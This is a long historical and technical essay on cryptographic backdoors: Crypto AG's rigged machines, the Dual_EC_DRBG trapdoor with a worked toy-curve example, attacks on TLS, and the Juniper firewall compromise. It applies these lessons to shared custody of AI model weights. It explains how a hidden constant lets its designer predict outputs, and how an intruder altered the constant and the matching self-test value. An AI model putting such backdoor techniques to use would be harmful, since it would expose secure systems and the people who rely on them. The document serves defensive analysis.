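Argentina used HC-500 machines when it fought Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Britain read its messages. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) gives two accounts of how the Argentines found out. In the more common one, they learned it from Ted Rowlands, a British member of parliament, who told the House of Commons on 3 April that British intelligence was reading Argentine diplomatic traffic. In the other, they found the evidence in papers carried by a British pilot they had shot down. They could not replace their machines during the war, so they began to change the keys every hour instead of every three days. This made codebreaking much harder, because an hour's traffic might not contain enough text for an attack.

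After the war the Argentines summoned Widman to Buenos Aires. He knew that their forces had also used two insecure analogue voice scramblers, one from Datotek and one from Crypto AG. He told them that the enemy had broken the scramblers but that the digital HC-500 machines remained absolutely secure. After a long debate they believed him and kept buying. The lie worked because the scramblers' weakness was a plausible explanation for what had happened.

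Widman handled other customers in similar ways. When Chile threatened to change to Datotek, an American maker, he said Datotek would not get an export licence, knowing that the NSA would block it. He also promised Chile its own, more secure cipher, and Chile stayed. Egypt's complaints worried him less. The features it criticised had nothing to do with security, so he concluded that the Egyptians were guessing. Egypt eventually bought machines from Mils Electronic in Austria, another company that Western intelligence partly controlled.

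### Hans Bühler and the newspapers

Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's top salesmen, on a business trip in March 1992 and held him for nine months. It accused him of spying, bribery, illegal contacts and drinking alcohol, but never of selling rigged machines. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably seized him in response to Switzerland's arrest of an Iranian suspected of killing Shapour Bakhtiar, a former Iranian prime minister. The arrest is therefore weak evidence that Iran knew the machines were rigged.

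According to a BND document, Iran distrusted the company partly because the United States had quickly given France intercepted messages that proved Iran's involvement in the same murder. But a Dutch intelligence source told Jacobs that Iran had encrypted those messages by hand, without a Crypto AG machine. When a government learns that somebody has read its messages, it often cannot tell which of its systems failed.

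Iran set Bühler's bail at $1 million. The White House refused to let the CIA pay half, so the BND paid all of it and passed the money covertly to Crypto AG. After his release in January 1993, Bühler began telling journalists that the company had built backdoors into its machines for German and American intelligence. The company dismissed him that March, which the owners thought unwise. He then contacted Frutiger, and in March 1994 he said on television that the BND was behind the company.

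The Baltimore Sun, the local newspaper of many NSA employees, published an investigation by Scott Shane on 10 December 1995. Shane had obtained the minutes of the Motorola meeting and named Nora Mackebee as the NSA employee who had attended under cover. Michael Grupe, Wagner's successor as chief executive, blamed disgruntled employees and called the rest invention. The report was largely correct, yet Crypto AG stayed in business for more than another twenty years. Its sales in those years are weaker evidence of customers' trust than those of the 1980s, because the company was losing money and depended on the CIA to keep it going.

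### What the Swiss police and Swiss intelligence knew

The Swiss Federal Police had known of the accusation since 1977, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. That year a former head of research at Crypto AG told them that German and American intelligence services owned the company and had its export machines deliberately weakened. He was right on both points. The police consulted the army's signals office, which advised them to obtain an exported machine and examine it.

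The office did not get a suitable machine until 1982, from a neighbouring country. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, even with a specific accusation to guide it. It had found only a discrepancy between the machine's circuits and its manual. This was the most direct test in the affair of whether experts could recognise a rigged machine. However, the committee's report does not name the model, so this machine may have had a secure cipher.

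In 1994, after Bühler's accusations, the police questioned him again, along with twenty current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe manipulated machines, and the others had heard rumours. The police also found signs that the company sold two grades of encryption, but decided that the evidence did not justify criminal proceedings. In their final report of May 1995, they admitted that they had not identified the true owners. They had traced the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. In 1997, at Crypto AG's request, they sent the company a letter summarising the inconclusive findings, which would have helped it reassure nervous customers.

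Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that the American and German services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. When the police asked, the service replied that it had no indication that foreign services were behind the company. The GPDel concluded that the service had put its own access and its relations with the Americans ahead of a criminal investigation, a decision it had no authority to make.

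The Swiss intelligence service used its knowledge of the weak ciphers to read other countries' messages. From 1993 it collected details of the ciphers and lists of the customers who had them, and after it became a civilian agency in 2001 it continued with American consent. It also needed intercepted traffic to decrypt. Switzerland could already intercept short-wave radio and began adding satellite links in 2000, and its satellite system, Onyx, was fully working in 2006. The committee's public report doesn't list the countries whose messages the service read. Philippe Bauer, a member of the committee, mentioned a hostage affair in Libya as a case where this access had helped, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*.

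Usually only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew. In 2017 the director of its successor agency refused a written note on the matter. The next director ordered a full assessment in 2019, and on 19 August that year he told the defence minister, Viola Amherd, that Crypto AG had worked with foreign services. The cabinet received a note for its meeting on 6 November, three months before the press reports. The committee found that neither service had informed any of Amherd's predecessors. The CIA's history claims that one of them, Kaspar Villiger, had heard about the owners from a member of parliament on Crypto AG's board. Villiger told the committee that he did not remember this, and the board member denied having known.

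The committee believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect its devices and influence their design. Sometime between 2002 and 2008, however, the government discovered that Omnisec, the CIA's other Swiss company, had sold it insecure equipment. Omnisec's customers had included the Swiss secret services, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The defence ministry then closed the security gap. Swiss intelligence had by then studied rigged ciphers for years, which may have made this one easier to recognise.

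### What the co-owners kept from each other

The CIA and the BND owned Crypto AG equally, but they did not have the same information. In November 1972 the NSA refused to tell the ZfCh how to break the H-460 and the T-450, because it had designed the machines' ciphers before the joint purchase. It agreed the following spring, on condition that nobody wrote the explanation down. The two sides shared intercepted messages but not their codebreaking methods. The Americans had also told the British about the operation without informing the Germans, who found out in 1973.

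The BND and the NSA disagreed most about allies. The BND wanted the company to keep making both secure and readable versions, with the secure ones for friendly countries, while the NSA wanted to sell readable machines to nearly everyone. The NSA largely prevailed, so its targets came to include Italy, Türkiye and other NATO members. The leaked documents also list the United Nations as a target.

Germany did resist rigging the new machines that Türkiye wanted from Crypto AG. The owners argued heatedly and could not agree. The Americans then turned to Philips, which built the special Aroflex described earlier. The Dutch authority that arranged this kept it secret from the Dutch codebreakers for several years. The NSA could still read Türkiye's messages, but the Germans no longer could.

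This lends some support to the BND officer's claim that the Americans changed some Crypto AG ciphers after 1994, which cut off Germany's access. He added that Germany would have been blind without help from Sweden. The CIA maintains that the sharing continued. Both services are parties to the dispute, so neither account settles it.

Widman was uneasy about the change in ownership. He thought joint ownership had let each owner keep the other honest, and he wondered what the CIA would do when it could decide alone. The dispute over Türkiye partly supports his view, because Germany was able to stop the company it co-owned from supplying a rigged machine. But Germany's veto covered only that company, and the Americans found another supplier.

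### The Maximator alliance

Germany also passed the ciphers on to its own partners. In 1976, Denmark, Sweden and Germany began cooperating to intercept and break messages. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. The group was named Maximator, after a Bavarian beer. Jacobs, a Dutch professor of computer security, revealed the alliance in 2020, relying on documents and three independent sources in Dutch intelligence. He wrote that it was still active.

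The members exchanged intercepted messages and the algorithms inside rigged machines, including those the BND knew through Crypto AG. They did not normally exchange "solutions", the methods for breaking an algorithm. Each country had to find its own, so that no partner could pass off invented messages as genuine decrypts. The BND did not tell the others that it owned the company.

This alliance allowed the Dutch to read Argentine naval and diplomatic messages before the Falklands War. A Dutch specialist then went to Britain and explained how the HC-500 machines worked, and the British codebreakers found the solution themselves. Crypto Museum says that the British turned to the Dutch because the NSA had refused to help, but a BND author was certain that the Americans had supplied the method. Jacobs suggests that Britain may have asked both and heard from the Dutch first. In each account, a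 weakness that two services had built into a machine helped a third country in a war.

Belgium was outside the Maximator alliance because the members thought it lacked the necessary skills. It bought weakened Crypto AG machines, and both Maximator and the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) could read its messages. It also replaced the secure Aroflex with the insecure civilian model for its diplomatic traffic.

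These alliances matter for shared custody of model weights because a quorum protects a member only if the others do not act together. Of the nine founding members in Forethought's proposal, five belong to the Five Eyes and two, Germany and the Netherlands, to Maximator. The remaining two, Japan and South Korea, appear on Crypto Museum's list of the operation's targets. If the other seven shared knowledge of a weakness in the hardware, as many of them did with Crypto AG's ciphers, they would have more than the six votes needed to use the weight key.

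### Why suspicion did not end the purchases

A customer that broke its own machine had proved that the cipher was weak, but not that anyone had weakened it on purpose. Crypto AG then supplied a new cipher that resisted the attack the customer had found, so the machine passed if the customer repeated its test. The NSA also learned from the complaint what that government's analysts could do, and so what the next cipher had to withstand. Some customers received their own ciphers, which made it harder for them to compare results.

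Leaving Crypto AG was also risky. The services spread rumours about the products of Gretag, the only serious competitor they did not control, while Crypto AG cut prices to keep its customers. A government that distrusted Crypto AG had no good way to tell that Gretag was safe and Mils was not.

A country could also build its own machines, as Iraq did when Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production, and Crypto AG largely lost the Iraqi market. But many of Crypto AG's customers lacked the mathematicians and engineers to do this, and even sound equipment failed when it was used carelessly. Before it sought new machines, Türkiye had used a French system based on random tapes, like the machines that Brazil gave up. But the Turks reused the tapes in a loop, which let several foreign services read their messages.

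Customers were also at a disadvantage because the intelligence services knew much more about codebreaking than anyone outside. Jacobs notes that intelligence agencies were using a powerful attack on shift registers before researchers published it in the late 1980s. By then cryptography had become an active academic field, and the NSA expected it to get harder to design algorithms that it could break but that would survive outside scrutiny.

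## The Dual_EC_DRBG random-number generator and its backdoor

The weakened ciphers in Crypto AG's machines had a drawback for the company's owners, because anyone skilled enough to find a weakness could use it, as Cuba probably did with the H-460. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA designed in the early 2000s, allows a backdoor without this drawback. Its design is public, but only someone who knows a particular secret number can predict its output. Outsiders can prove that the number exists without being able to calculate it.

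DRBG stands for deterministic random bit generator, the algorithm a device combines with its physical source of noise. If an HSM created the weight key with Dual_EC_DRBG, anyone who knew the secret number could work out the key from a random value the device had released shortly before.

### Multiplying points on an elliptic curve

The name Dual_EC refers to two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Such a curve is the set of points that satisfy an equation like

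y² = x³ + 2x + 2 (mod 17).

The point (5, 1) is on this curve, because 5³ + 2·5 + 2 = 137, which is 1 modulo 17, and 1² is also 1. So is (5, 16), because 16 is −1 modulo 17, so its square is also 1. Points on the curve come in pairs like this, with the same x and opposite y.

The straight line through two points meets the curve at a third point, and the partner of that third point is their sum. When a point is added to itself, the tangent at that point replaces the line. The tangent at Q = (5, 1) gives 2Q = (6, 3). The line through (6, 3) and (5, 1) has a slope of (3 − 1)/(6 − 5) = 2. The first coordinate of their sum is the slope squared minus the first coordinates of the two points, 4 − 6 − 5 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17. The second coordinate is 2·(5 − 10) − 1 = −11, which is 6 modulo 17. So 3Q = (10, 6).

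Repeating this gives all the multiples of Q:

| k | kQ | (19 − k)Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | (5, 16) |
| 2 | (6, 3) | (6, 14) |
| 3 | (10, 6) | (10, 11) |
| 4 | (3, 1) | (3, 16) |
| 5 | (9, 16) | (9, 1) |
| 6 | (16, 13) | (16, 4) |
| 7 | (0, 6) | (0, 11) |
| 8 | (13, 7) | (13, 10) |
| 9 | (7, 6) | (7, 11) |

The nineteenth multiple is a special point that acts as zero, after which the sequence starts again. kQ depends only on the remainder when k is divided by 19, so 21Q is the same point as 2Q.

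Multiplying a point by a number is quick even when the number is huge. On P-256, the 256-bit curve most often used with Dual_EC, it takes about 256 doublings and at most as many additions. The reverse calculation starts with two points P and Q and finds the number d for which P = dQ. On the small curve, you can read d from the table, but on P-256 the best published method would take roughly 2¹²⁸ additions, which no computer can do.

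### How one output reveals the next state

The generator keeps a secret number s, its state, which it first sets from a physical source of noise. Each time the device needs random bits, the generator replaces s with x(sP), where x() is the first coordinate of a point, and then outputs x(sQ). The output does not help an ordinary attacker, because recovering s from sQ is the hard problem just described.

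An attacker who knows d doesn't need s. The output is the first coordinate of sQ, and the curve's equation gives the second, apart from its sign. Multiplying this point by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The sign makes no difference, because two partner points still have the same first coordinate after multiplication. From then on, the attacker can run the generator in parallel with the victim.

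On the small curve, let Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, so that P = 3Q = (10, 6). If the starting state is 2, the generator does the following:

| Step | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x(2P) = x(6Q) = 16 | x(16Q) = 10 |
| 2 | x(16P) = x(48Q) = x(10Q) = 7 | x(7Q) = 0 |
| 3 | x(7P) = x(21Q) = x(2Q) = 6 | x(6Q) = 16 |

The attacker sees the first output, 10. Two points have this first coordinate, (10, 6) and (10, 11). Multiplying them by 3 gives (7, 6) and (7, 11), so the next state must be 7. The attacker then calculates the next two outputs, x(7Q) = 0 and x(6Q) = 16, before the generator produces them.

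A designer who wants to know d can choose it before publishing anything. In the standard, P is the curve's usual starting point, so the designer can choose only Q. The designer picks a secret number e, publishes Q = eP, which looks like any other point, and gets d by inverting e. On the small curve, where d is 3, e is 13 because 13 × 3 = 39, which is 1 modulo 19.

The real generator cuts off the first 16 bits of the 256-bit coordinate and outputs the other 240 (30 bytes). The attacker therefore has to try all 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible values of the missing bits. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* explains that only about half of these belong to a point on the curve, which leaves some 32,000 candidates. The attacker multiplies each candidate point by d, calculates the next output, and compares it with the device's actual output. Two more bytes of output are usually enough to identify the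 right candidate.

An attacker who sees some of the generator's output can use the backdoor to calculate later keys but not earlier ones, because calculating an earlier state from a later one requires solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The device can also protect a later key by adding enough fresh randomness between the visible output and the key.

### How the NSA's points entered the standards

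The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) all standardised Dual_EC. The work began around 1998 in an ANSI committee for banking standards. According to *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a set of slides from December 2013 by the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey, the work had made little progress by the time he joined in 2003, and it eventually became mainly an effort of NIST and the NSA.

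ISO was writing its own standard at the same time. Its 2003 draft did not contain Dual_EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it. The United States objected to the entire draft and attached a 153-page replacement based on the ANSI draft, with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. ISO published a standard that included Dual_EC in 2005. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe these events in *Dual EC*, using the committee's papers. They presume that an internal NSA memo was referring to them when it mentioned "a challenge in finesse", though the memo's published wording leaves this uncertain.

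Don Johnson of the security company Entrust first presented the generator publicly at a NIST workshop in July 2004. He claimed that "increased assurance" justified its slowness. NSA staff attended but left the presentation to him. On 27 October, Kelsey asked Johnson by email where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He wrote that Q could also have come from an open procedure, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The private key he described is the secret number that opens the backdoor. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

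Kelsey was also poorly placed to judge the design. In a draft from this period, he wrote beside the passage on Dual_EC's security that he was "really blowing smoke here" and asked whether Johnson or somebody from the NSA could check it. The final NIST standard listed him and a colleague as its authors and did not mention that Dual_EC came from the NSA.

Several people discovered the backdoor before NIST published the standard. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom described it in a patent application in January 2005. They proposed using it to give law enforcement access to encrypted traffic, and described ways to prevent the backdoor. The US Department of Defense reviewed the application and did not ask for secrecy, so the application appeared online in July 2006, a month after the standard. Hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013. Brown later said he had wanted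 to make the possibility of a backdoor known quietly, and had expected others' publicity in 2007 to make NIST drop the default points.

Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, told the ANSI committee about the problem in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted to keep them for devices that already used them. According to Kelsey's slides, the committee did not consider the threat real. It let manufacturers generate their own points, but the NIST standard advised against this and ruled out government certification for products that used them. Kelsey said he knew of nobody who had used the option, but the network equipment company Juniper already had its own Q in its firewalls. Kelsey (2015) also said that Dual_EC had a champion on the editing committee.

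### A bias that NIST left in place

Cryptographers outside the committee first objected to bias in the generator's output, a separate fault from the backdoor. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, wrote to NIST in March 2006 that the bias was measurable. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in Eindhoven improved his attack on the generator in May.

The generator's output is biased because it cuts off so few bits. For a truly random 240-bit string, an average of 65,536 curve points have a first coordinate ending in that string. For a string the generator produced, the average is 65,537, because at least one such point must exist, the one the output came from. After 2.5 hours on a personal computer, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko could tell the generator's output from random bits 54.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random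 Bit Generator* (Mui, Tang and Walsh, 2025) estimates that reliable detection takes about a million outputs.

Gjøsteen called the practical effect modest, and a million outputs is a lot to collect for so little information. But a slow generator promoted for its mathematical assurance should not have had this fault. Simply discarding more bits of each coordinate would have both removed the bias and closed the backdoor. If half the bits had been discarded, an attacker would have had to try 2¹²⁸ values instead of 65,536. NIST published the standard in June 2006 with the bias unchanged.

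NIST changed the generator in March 2007, which made the backdoor more useful. The standard lets a device mix additional input, such as the time of day, into the state s before each request. In the 2006 version, the generator combined this input with s before multiplying by P, so an attacker who had calculated sP from an output could not calculate the new state, even after guessing the input correctly. The 2007 version adds a step at the end of each request that replaces s with x(sP), which the attacker can calculate. The attacker then only has to guess the input to find the new state.

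The official reason for the change was to protect earlier random numbers if someone stole the generator's internal state. Bernstein and his co-authors point out that a simpler and faster change would have done this without repairing the backdoor. That makes the change suspicious, but it may have had little practical effect, since none of researchers' later attacks on real software depended on it.

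### From a conference talk to withdrawal

In August 2007, Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow presented the backdoor in a short talk at Crypto, the main annual conference on cryptography. They had replaced Q with their own point, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to find the generator's state. They stated in capital letters in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately putting a backdoor there. They suggested cutting off about half of each output and generating a new random Q for each use.

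NIST kept the algorithm. In a letter to the security writer Bruce Schneier, who had warned against it in Wired magazine that November, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. Outsiders could hardly have supplied that evidence, because the generator behaves the same way whether or not someone knows d, so no test of a device can show whether anyone does.

Dozens of commercial products then contained Dual_EC, and it was the default generator in BSAFE, a widely sold software library from the American company RSA Security. Most cryptographers thought it was out of use, partly because it was at least a hundred times slower than the alternatives.

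On 5 September 2013, the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA, which described a programme costing $250 million a year to make commercial security products easier to exploit. According to the New York Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness the two Microsoft researchers had found. That month, NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC, and on 19 September RSA told developers the same, as *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) noted. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the preferred or default generator in BSAFE.

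RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, replied in February 2014 that the company's market for encryption tools was increasingly limited to the US government and its suppliers, and that the default had helped it meet certification requirements. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST removed the algorithm in a draft that April and published the final revision on 24 June 2015, nearly eight years after the conference talk.

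### What the evidence proves about the NSA

The mathematics proves that whoever chose Q could have known d. Kelsey's slides show that the points came from the NSA's designers. Johnson's email is good, though second-hand, evidence that the NSA had blocked an openly generated Q. If he was also right that Q was the public key for a random private key, somebody at the agency must have had e when they calculated Q, and d can be calculated from e in a single step.

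Nobody has published d, so the claim that the NSA kept and used it is an inference. The evidence consists of the leaked memos, the reported payment to RSA, and a series of decisions that left the backdoor open. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, reviewed NIST's work in 2014 as one of its outside experts. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* quotes his view that the evidence supported the hypothesis that the NSA had been caught with "its hands in the cookie jar".

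Richard George was technical director of the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, its defensive branch, from 2003 to 2011. In May 2014 he offered an innocent explanation. He said that the agency wanted the generator for its own use, that he had assured the people writing the standard that nobody else would choose anything so ugly and slow, and that others were free to put in their own points. This would explain why the NSA wanted to keep its Q in the standard, but not why Johnson could not discuss a different Q. It also fits badly with the reported payment to RSA and with the rule that denied certification to products that used other points.

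Justin Schuh, a specialist in software vulnerabilities, called the idea of a deliberate backdoor "crackpot" on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. He argued that it makes no sense to anyone who knows how the NSA is organised. He conceded that cryptography is not his field, and his argument does little to explain Johnson's email. A deliberate backdoor remains the most likely explanation, but the public evidence for it is circumstantial.

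A custody body would have enough reason to refuse such a device without settling this, because one member's agency supplied the constants and the other members cannot tell how it made them.

### What an attack on web connections costs

George also said that critics underestimated how hard the backdoor was to use in practice, and challenged them to try it with their own points. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues had published such a test a month earlier, in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014). They studied TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. When a browser connects, the server sends some random values unencrypted and then makes a secret key. If Dual_EC produces both, the public values can reveal the key.

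Since the researchers did not know the real d, they chose their own e, calculated a new Q from it, and put this point into four software libraries. They then recorded connections and attacked the recordings. The table gives the longest time each attack could take on a cluster of 16 processors.

| Library | Output the attacker sees | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 30 bytes and part of the next block | About 2 seconds |
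| BSAFE for Java | 28 bytes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, several connections | 28 bytes | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection | 32 bytes, partly altered | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL (repaired), only the exact time unknown | 32 bytes | About 1 second |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number also unknown | 32 bytes | 83 minutes |

Most of the differences in how hard each implementation is to attack come from small programming decisions. The C version of BSAFE saves unused random bytes for the next request, so the two public values in a connection together form a complete block of output. The attacker then has to guess only the usual 16 bits for each of 30 possible starting positions. The Java version reveals 28 bytes, so the attacker has to guess 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities. With about 100,000 processors, the size of a large supercomputer at the time, the attacks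 on BSAFE and SChannel would each take less than a second.

OpenSSL was the only library that mixed in additional input, which consisted of the time, a counter and the process ID. An attacker can guess these values if there are few enough possibilities, but each unknown bit of the counter doubles the work. A bug also protected OpenSSL by accident. Although its version of Dual_EC had passed government certification, the bug shut the generator down as soon as it started, and the researchers had to fix this before they could attack it.

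If the server signs its messages with DSA or ECDSA, two common signature methods, one successful attack also reveals the secret random number used in a signature. The attacker can calculate the server's permanent signing key from that number, even if the key was not generated with Dual_EC. An HSM with this generator could likewise leak a sound signing key that its owner had generated elsewhere and imported.

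It is unclear how many systems were exposed. When the researchers contacted servers across the internet, 21.8 million answered, and only 720 had the mark that BSAFE for Java leaves by default. That count is a minimum, since administrators can turn the mark off and the C version usually has none. Another 2.7 million servers appeared to run SChannel, but Windows uses Dual_EC only if someone selects it. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reports that Rivest thought the direct damage might be small, because few people may have used the generator, but considered the harm to NIST's credibility much greater.

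Some proposed changes to TLS would have made the attack easier. In 2008 Margaret Salter of the NSA and Eric Rescorla, an independent engineer, proposed Extended Random, an option that makes both sides send longer public random values. The US Department of Defense had requested it, saying these values should be at least twice as long as the security level. Bernstein and his co-authors found no security benefit in this, since the existing values were already long enough never to repeat in practice. With Extended Random, an attacker would have to guess only 16 bits instead of 32, which cuts the work by a factor of 65,536. The proposal never became a standard. RSA had written it into BSAFE, but it was switched off in the versions the researchers examined.

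### Constants that anyone can check

The open procedure that Johnson was not allowed to discuss would have prevented this backdoor. Someone publishes a piece of text, called a seed, and runs it through a hash function, a public algorithm that turns any input into an unpredictable number of fixed length. That number becomes the first coordinate of Q. If no point has that coordinate, they try the next seed. Anyone can repeat the calculation. A designer who first chose e and calculated Q = eP would then have to find a seed that produces that point, which is infeasible.

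Trying many seeds would not help the designer either, because each one gives a point whose d is just as hard to calculate as before. The protection is weaker when the designer knows a secret flaw that affects a small share of all possible constants, because the designer can then try seeds until one produces a flawed constant.

Elliptic curves are themselves an example, because someone has to choose the numbers in their equations. *NIST Update* (Regenscheid, 2014) describes the search that produced most of the curves NIST recommends for signatures and key exchange. Somebody chose a seed, hashed it, tested the resulting curve, and started again if it failed. Standards call these curves "verifiably random", but a buyer can verify only the hash calculation, not how many seeds the designer tried or why the designer chose this one.

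The BADA55 Research Team, which includes Bernstein and Lange, showed how much freedom this leaves a designer. They decided in advance that a number in the curve's equation would begin with BADA55EC in hexadecimal, which happens in about one of every 4.3 billion curves. After about two days on 41 graphics processors, they had curves that met this condition and passed all the usual security tests. A designer who knew of a flaw that occurs in one of every billion curves could have hidden it in the same way.

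A stricter approach takes the seed from a well-known mathematical constant such as π, so that the designer appears to have had no choice. Cryptographers call these constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". But the designer still chooses the constant, the hash function, and the way to convert one into the other. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) showed in *How to manipulate curve standards* that just 17 constants and their reciprocals, combined with other ordinary-looking choices, were enough to generate millions of curves with procedures resembling that of Brainpool, a curve standard from 2005. One of their sample curves starts from the cosine of 1. Even a rule that picks the simplest or fastest curve, like one that Microsoft researchers had proposed, left hundreds of thousands of possibilities.

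These results show what a dishonest designer could do, but not that anybody has done it. They also apply only if there is a secret flaw common enough for such a search to find, and nobody has shown that one exists for the curves in use. The team's finding about the Brainpool curves is harder to dismiss. When the team repeated Brainpool's own calculation, it found that none of the curves below 512 bits came from the procedure the standard described. Apparently nobody had checked this before, although the standard had advertised the curves as verifiable.

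A custody body can avoid the problem in its random numbers by choosing another generator. The other three in the NIST standard use a hash function or a cipher and have no P and Q. The body would still need curves if it used elliptic-curve signatures. If the members generated new curves, they could first fix the procedure, down to the hash function and the number format, and only then create the seed from random numbers that every member had already committed to. No member could then steer the result by trying alternatives. If they used existing curves, at least one member that did not trust the designer should repeat the published calculation.

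## How an intruder took over the Dual_EC weakness in Juniper firewalls

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, built Dual_EC into its NetScreen firewalls in 2008 and used its own Q instead of the NSA's. By August 2012 an intruder had broken into the company's network and replaced that Q with another. Juniper shipped the altered software for more than three years without noticing.

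The firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt the traffic between an organisation's sites as it crosses the internet. Anyone who could predict a firewall's random numbers could record this traffic and decrypt it without access to the device.

Most of the technical evidence comes from a team that included Stephen Checkoway, who had also led the attacks on web software. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) analyzed dozens of versions of ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system, going back nearly ten years. They did not have Juniper's source code, so they reconstructed the program from the machine code that Juniper had sent to customers.

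### Five changes in one release

ScreenOS 6.2, released in October 2008, was the first version they found with Dual_EC. It kept the older generator, X9.31, which makes random numbers with an ordinary cipher. Dual_EC was only supposed to supply that cipher's key and a starting value. This should have been safe, because the backdoor works only for someone who sees Dual_EC's own output. But five changes in this release together exposed that output:

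| Part of the system | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of X9.31's key | Unpredictable data collected by the device | Dual_EC with Juniper's Q |
| New key for X9.31 | Every 10,000 requests | Every request |
| Loop counter and output memory | Separate for each routine | Shared between routines |
| Public random number in each connection | 20 bytes | 32 bytes |
| When the device makes that number | During the connection | In advance, usually before the secret |

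The shared counter disabled X9.31. When the firewall needs random bytes, its main routine sets the counter to 0 and calls a second routine to get a new key. Dual_EC writes 32 bytes into the output memory, and the second routine copies 8 of them as X9.31's starting value and 24 as its key. The second routine tracks its progress with the same counter and leaves it at 32. The main routine should then have X9.31 overwrite the memory, 8 bytes at a time, until the counter reaches 32. Since the counter is already at 32, X9.31 never runs, and the firewall uses Dual_EC's 32 bytes unchanged.

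Some of these bytes then travelled over the internet unencrypted. When two devices set up a VPN connection, each normally sends the other a nonce, a random number that is used once and does not have to be secret. An attacker who knew d, the secret number behind Q, and saw a 20-byte nonce would have had to guess the other 12 bytes of the coordinate. Those bytes have 2⁹⁶ possible values, far too many to try. A 32-byte nonce contains 30 bytes of one coordinate and two bytes of the next, which is all the attack described earlier needs. Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes. Extended Random would have helped an attacker on web connections in the same way.

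The attacker also needs a nonce that the device made before the connection's secret, because the backdoor reveals only later outputs. To save time, ScreenOS 6.2 prepared both kinds of number in advance and filled its store of nonces first, although its code seems to make the secret first. On a firewall with one VPN configured, the generator's first four outputs became nonces, and the fifth and sixth became secrets. The first connection used output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its secret, so an attacker could calculate the secret from the nonce alone. Without the store of nonces, an attacker would have had to observe an earlier connection to the same firewall.

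As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made all five changes, but it is unclear whether anyone intended them to work together. Preparing numbers in advance makes connections faster, and a shared counter is an ordinary programming mistake. It is harder to explain why Juniper added a slow generator to supply a key to one that already worked, and why everything an attacker needed arrived in the same release. Researchers cannot determine intent from the firmware, and Juniper has not released the internal records that might show it.

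### A test on a real firewall

To check their analysis, the team bought a Juniper SSG 550M firewall. They chose their own secret number, calculated a matching Q, and put that Q into the firmware. They also had to change a checksum and the stored answer to a self-test. The firewall had no signing certificate installed, so it accepted the modified firmware without a valid signature.

They then set up three VPN connections with different settings and recorded the traffic. They decrypted each connection using only its own recorded packets.

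In the older version of the connection protocol, traffic was safe from this attack if the two devices shared a strong password or encrypted the nonces. The newer version had no such protection. The experiment therefore shows that anyone with the right secret number could have read much of the traffic from 2008 onward. It cannot show whether anyone had the number for Juniper's original Q.

### Why Juniper's safeguards failed

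After NIST advised against Dual_EC in September 2013, Juniper published a notice saying its firewalls should still be safe because the company had generated its own points and because X9.31 processed Dual_EC's output before the firewall used it.

New points help only if nobody knows the matching secret number, and Juniper has never explained how it generated Q. Matthew Green, who co-wrote the study, pointed out on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the company could have removed this doubt by generating Q from a hash of some English text. X9.31, the other safeguard, never ran. The notice was also out of date, because by then Juniper had been shipping the intruder's Q for more than a year.

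Willem Pinckaers found the faulty counter after several experienced researchers had missed it, even though they knew that the routine probably contained a bug. The laboratory that evaluated ScreenOS for US government certification had also failed to notice that X9.31 never ran. Juniper's certification documents listed other approved algorithms but not Dual_EC, according to a June 2020 letter from members of Congress that cyberwar.nl (2020) reproduced.

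### How the intruder replaced Q

The intruder changed Juniper's source code before the company released new versions of ScreenOS in August and September 2012. The intruder changed only two values in the generator, the first coordinate of Q and the stored answer for the self-test. The self-test runs Dual_EC from a known state and compares the result with the stored answer, so it would have failed with the old answer. The new output looked just as random as the old, so customers could not have detected the change by testing their firewalls.

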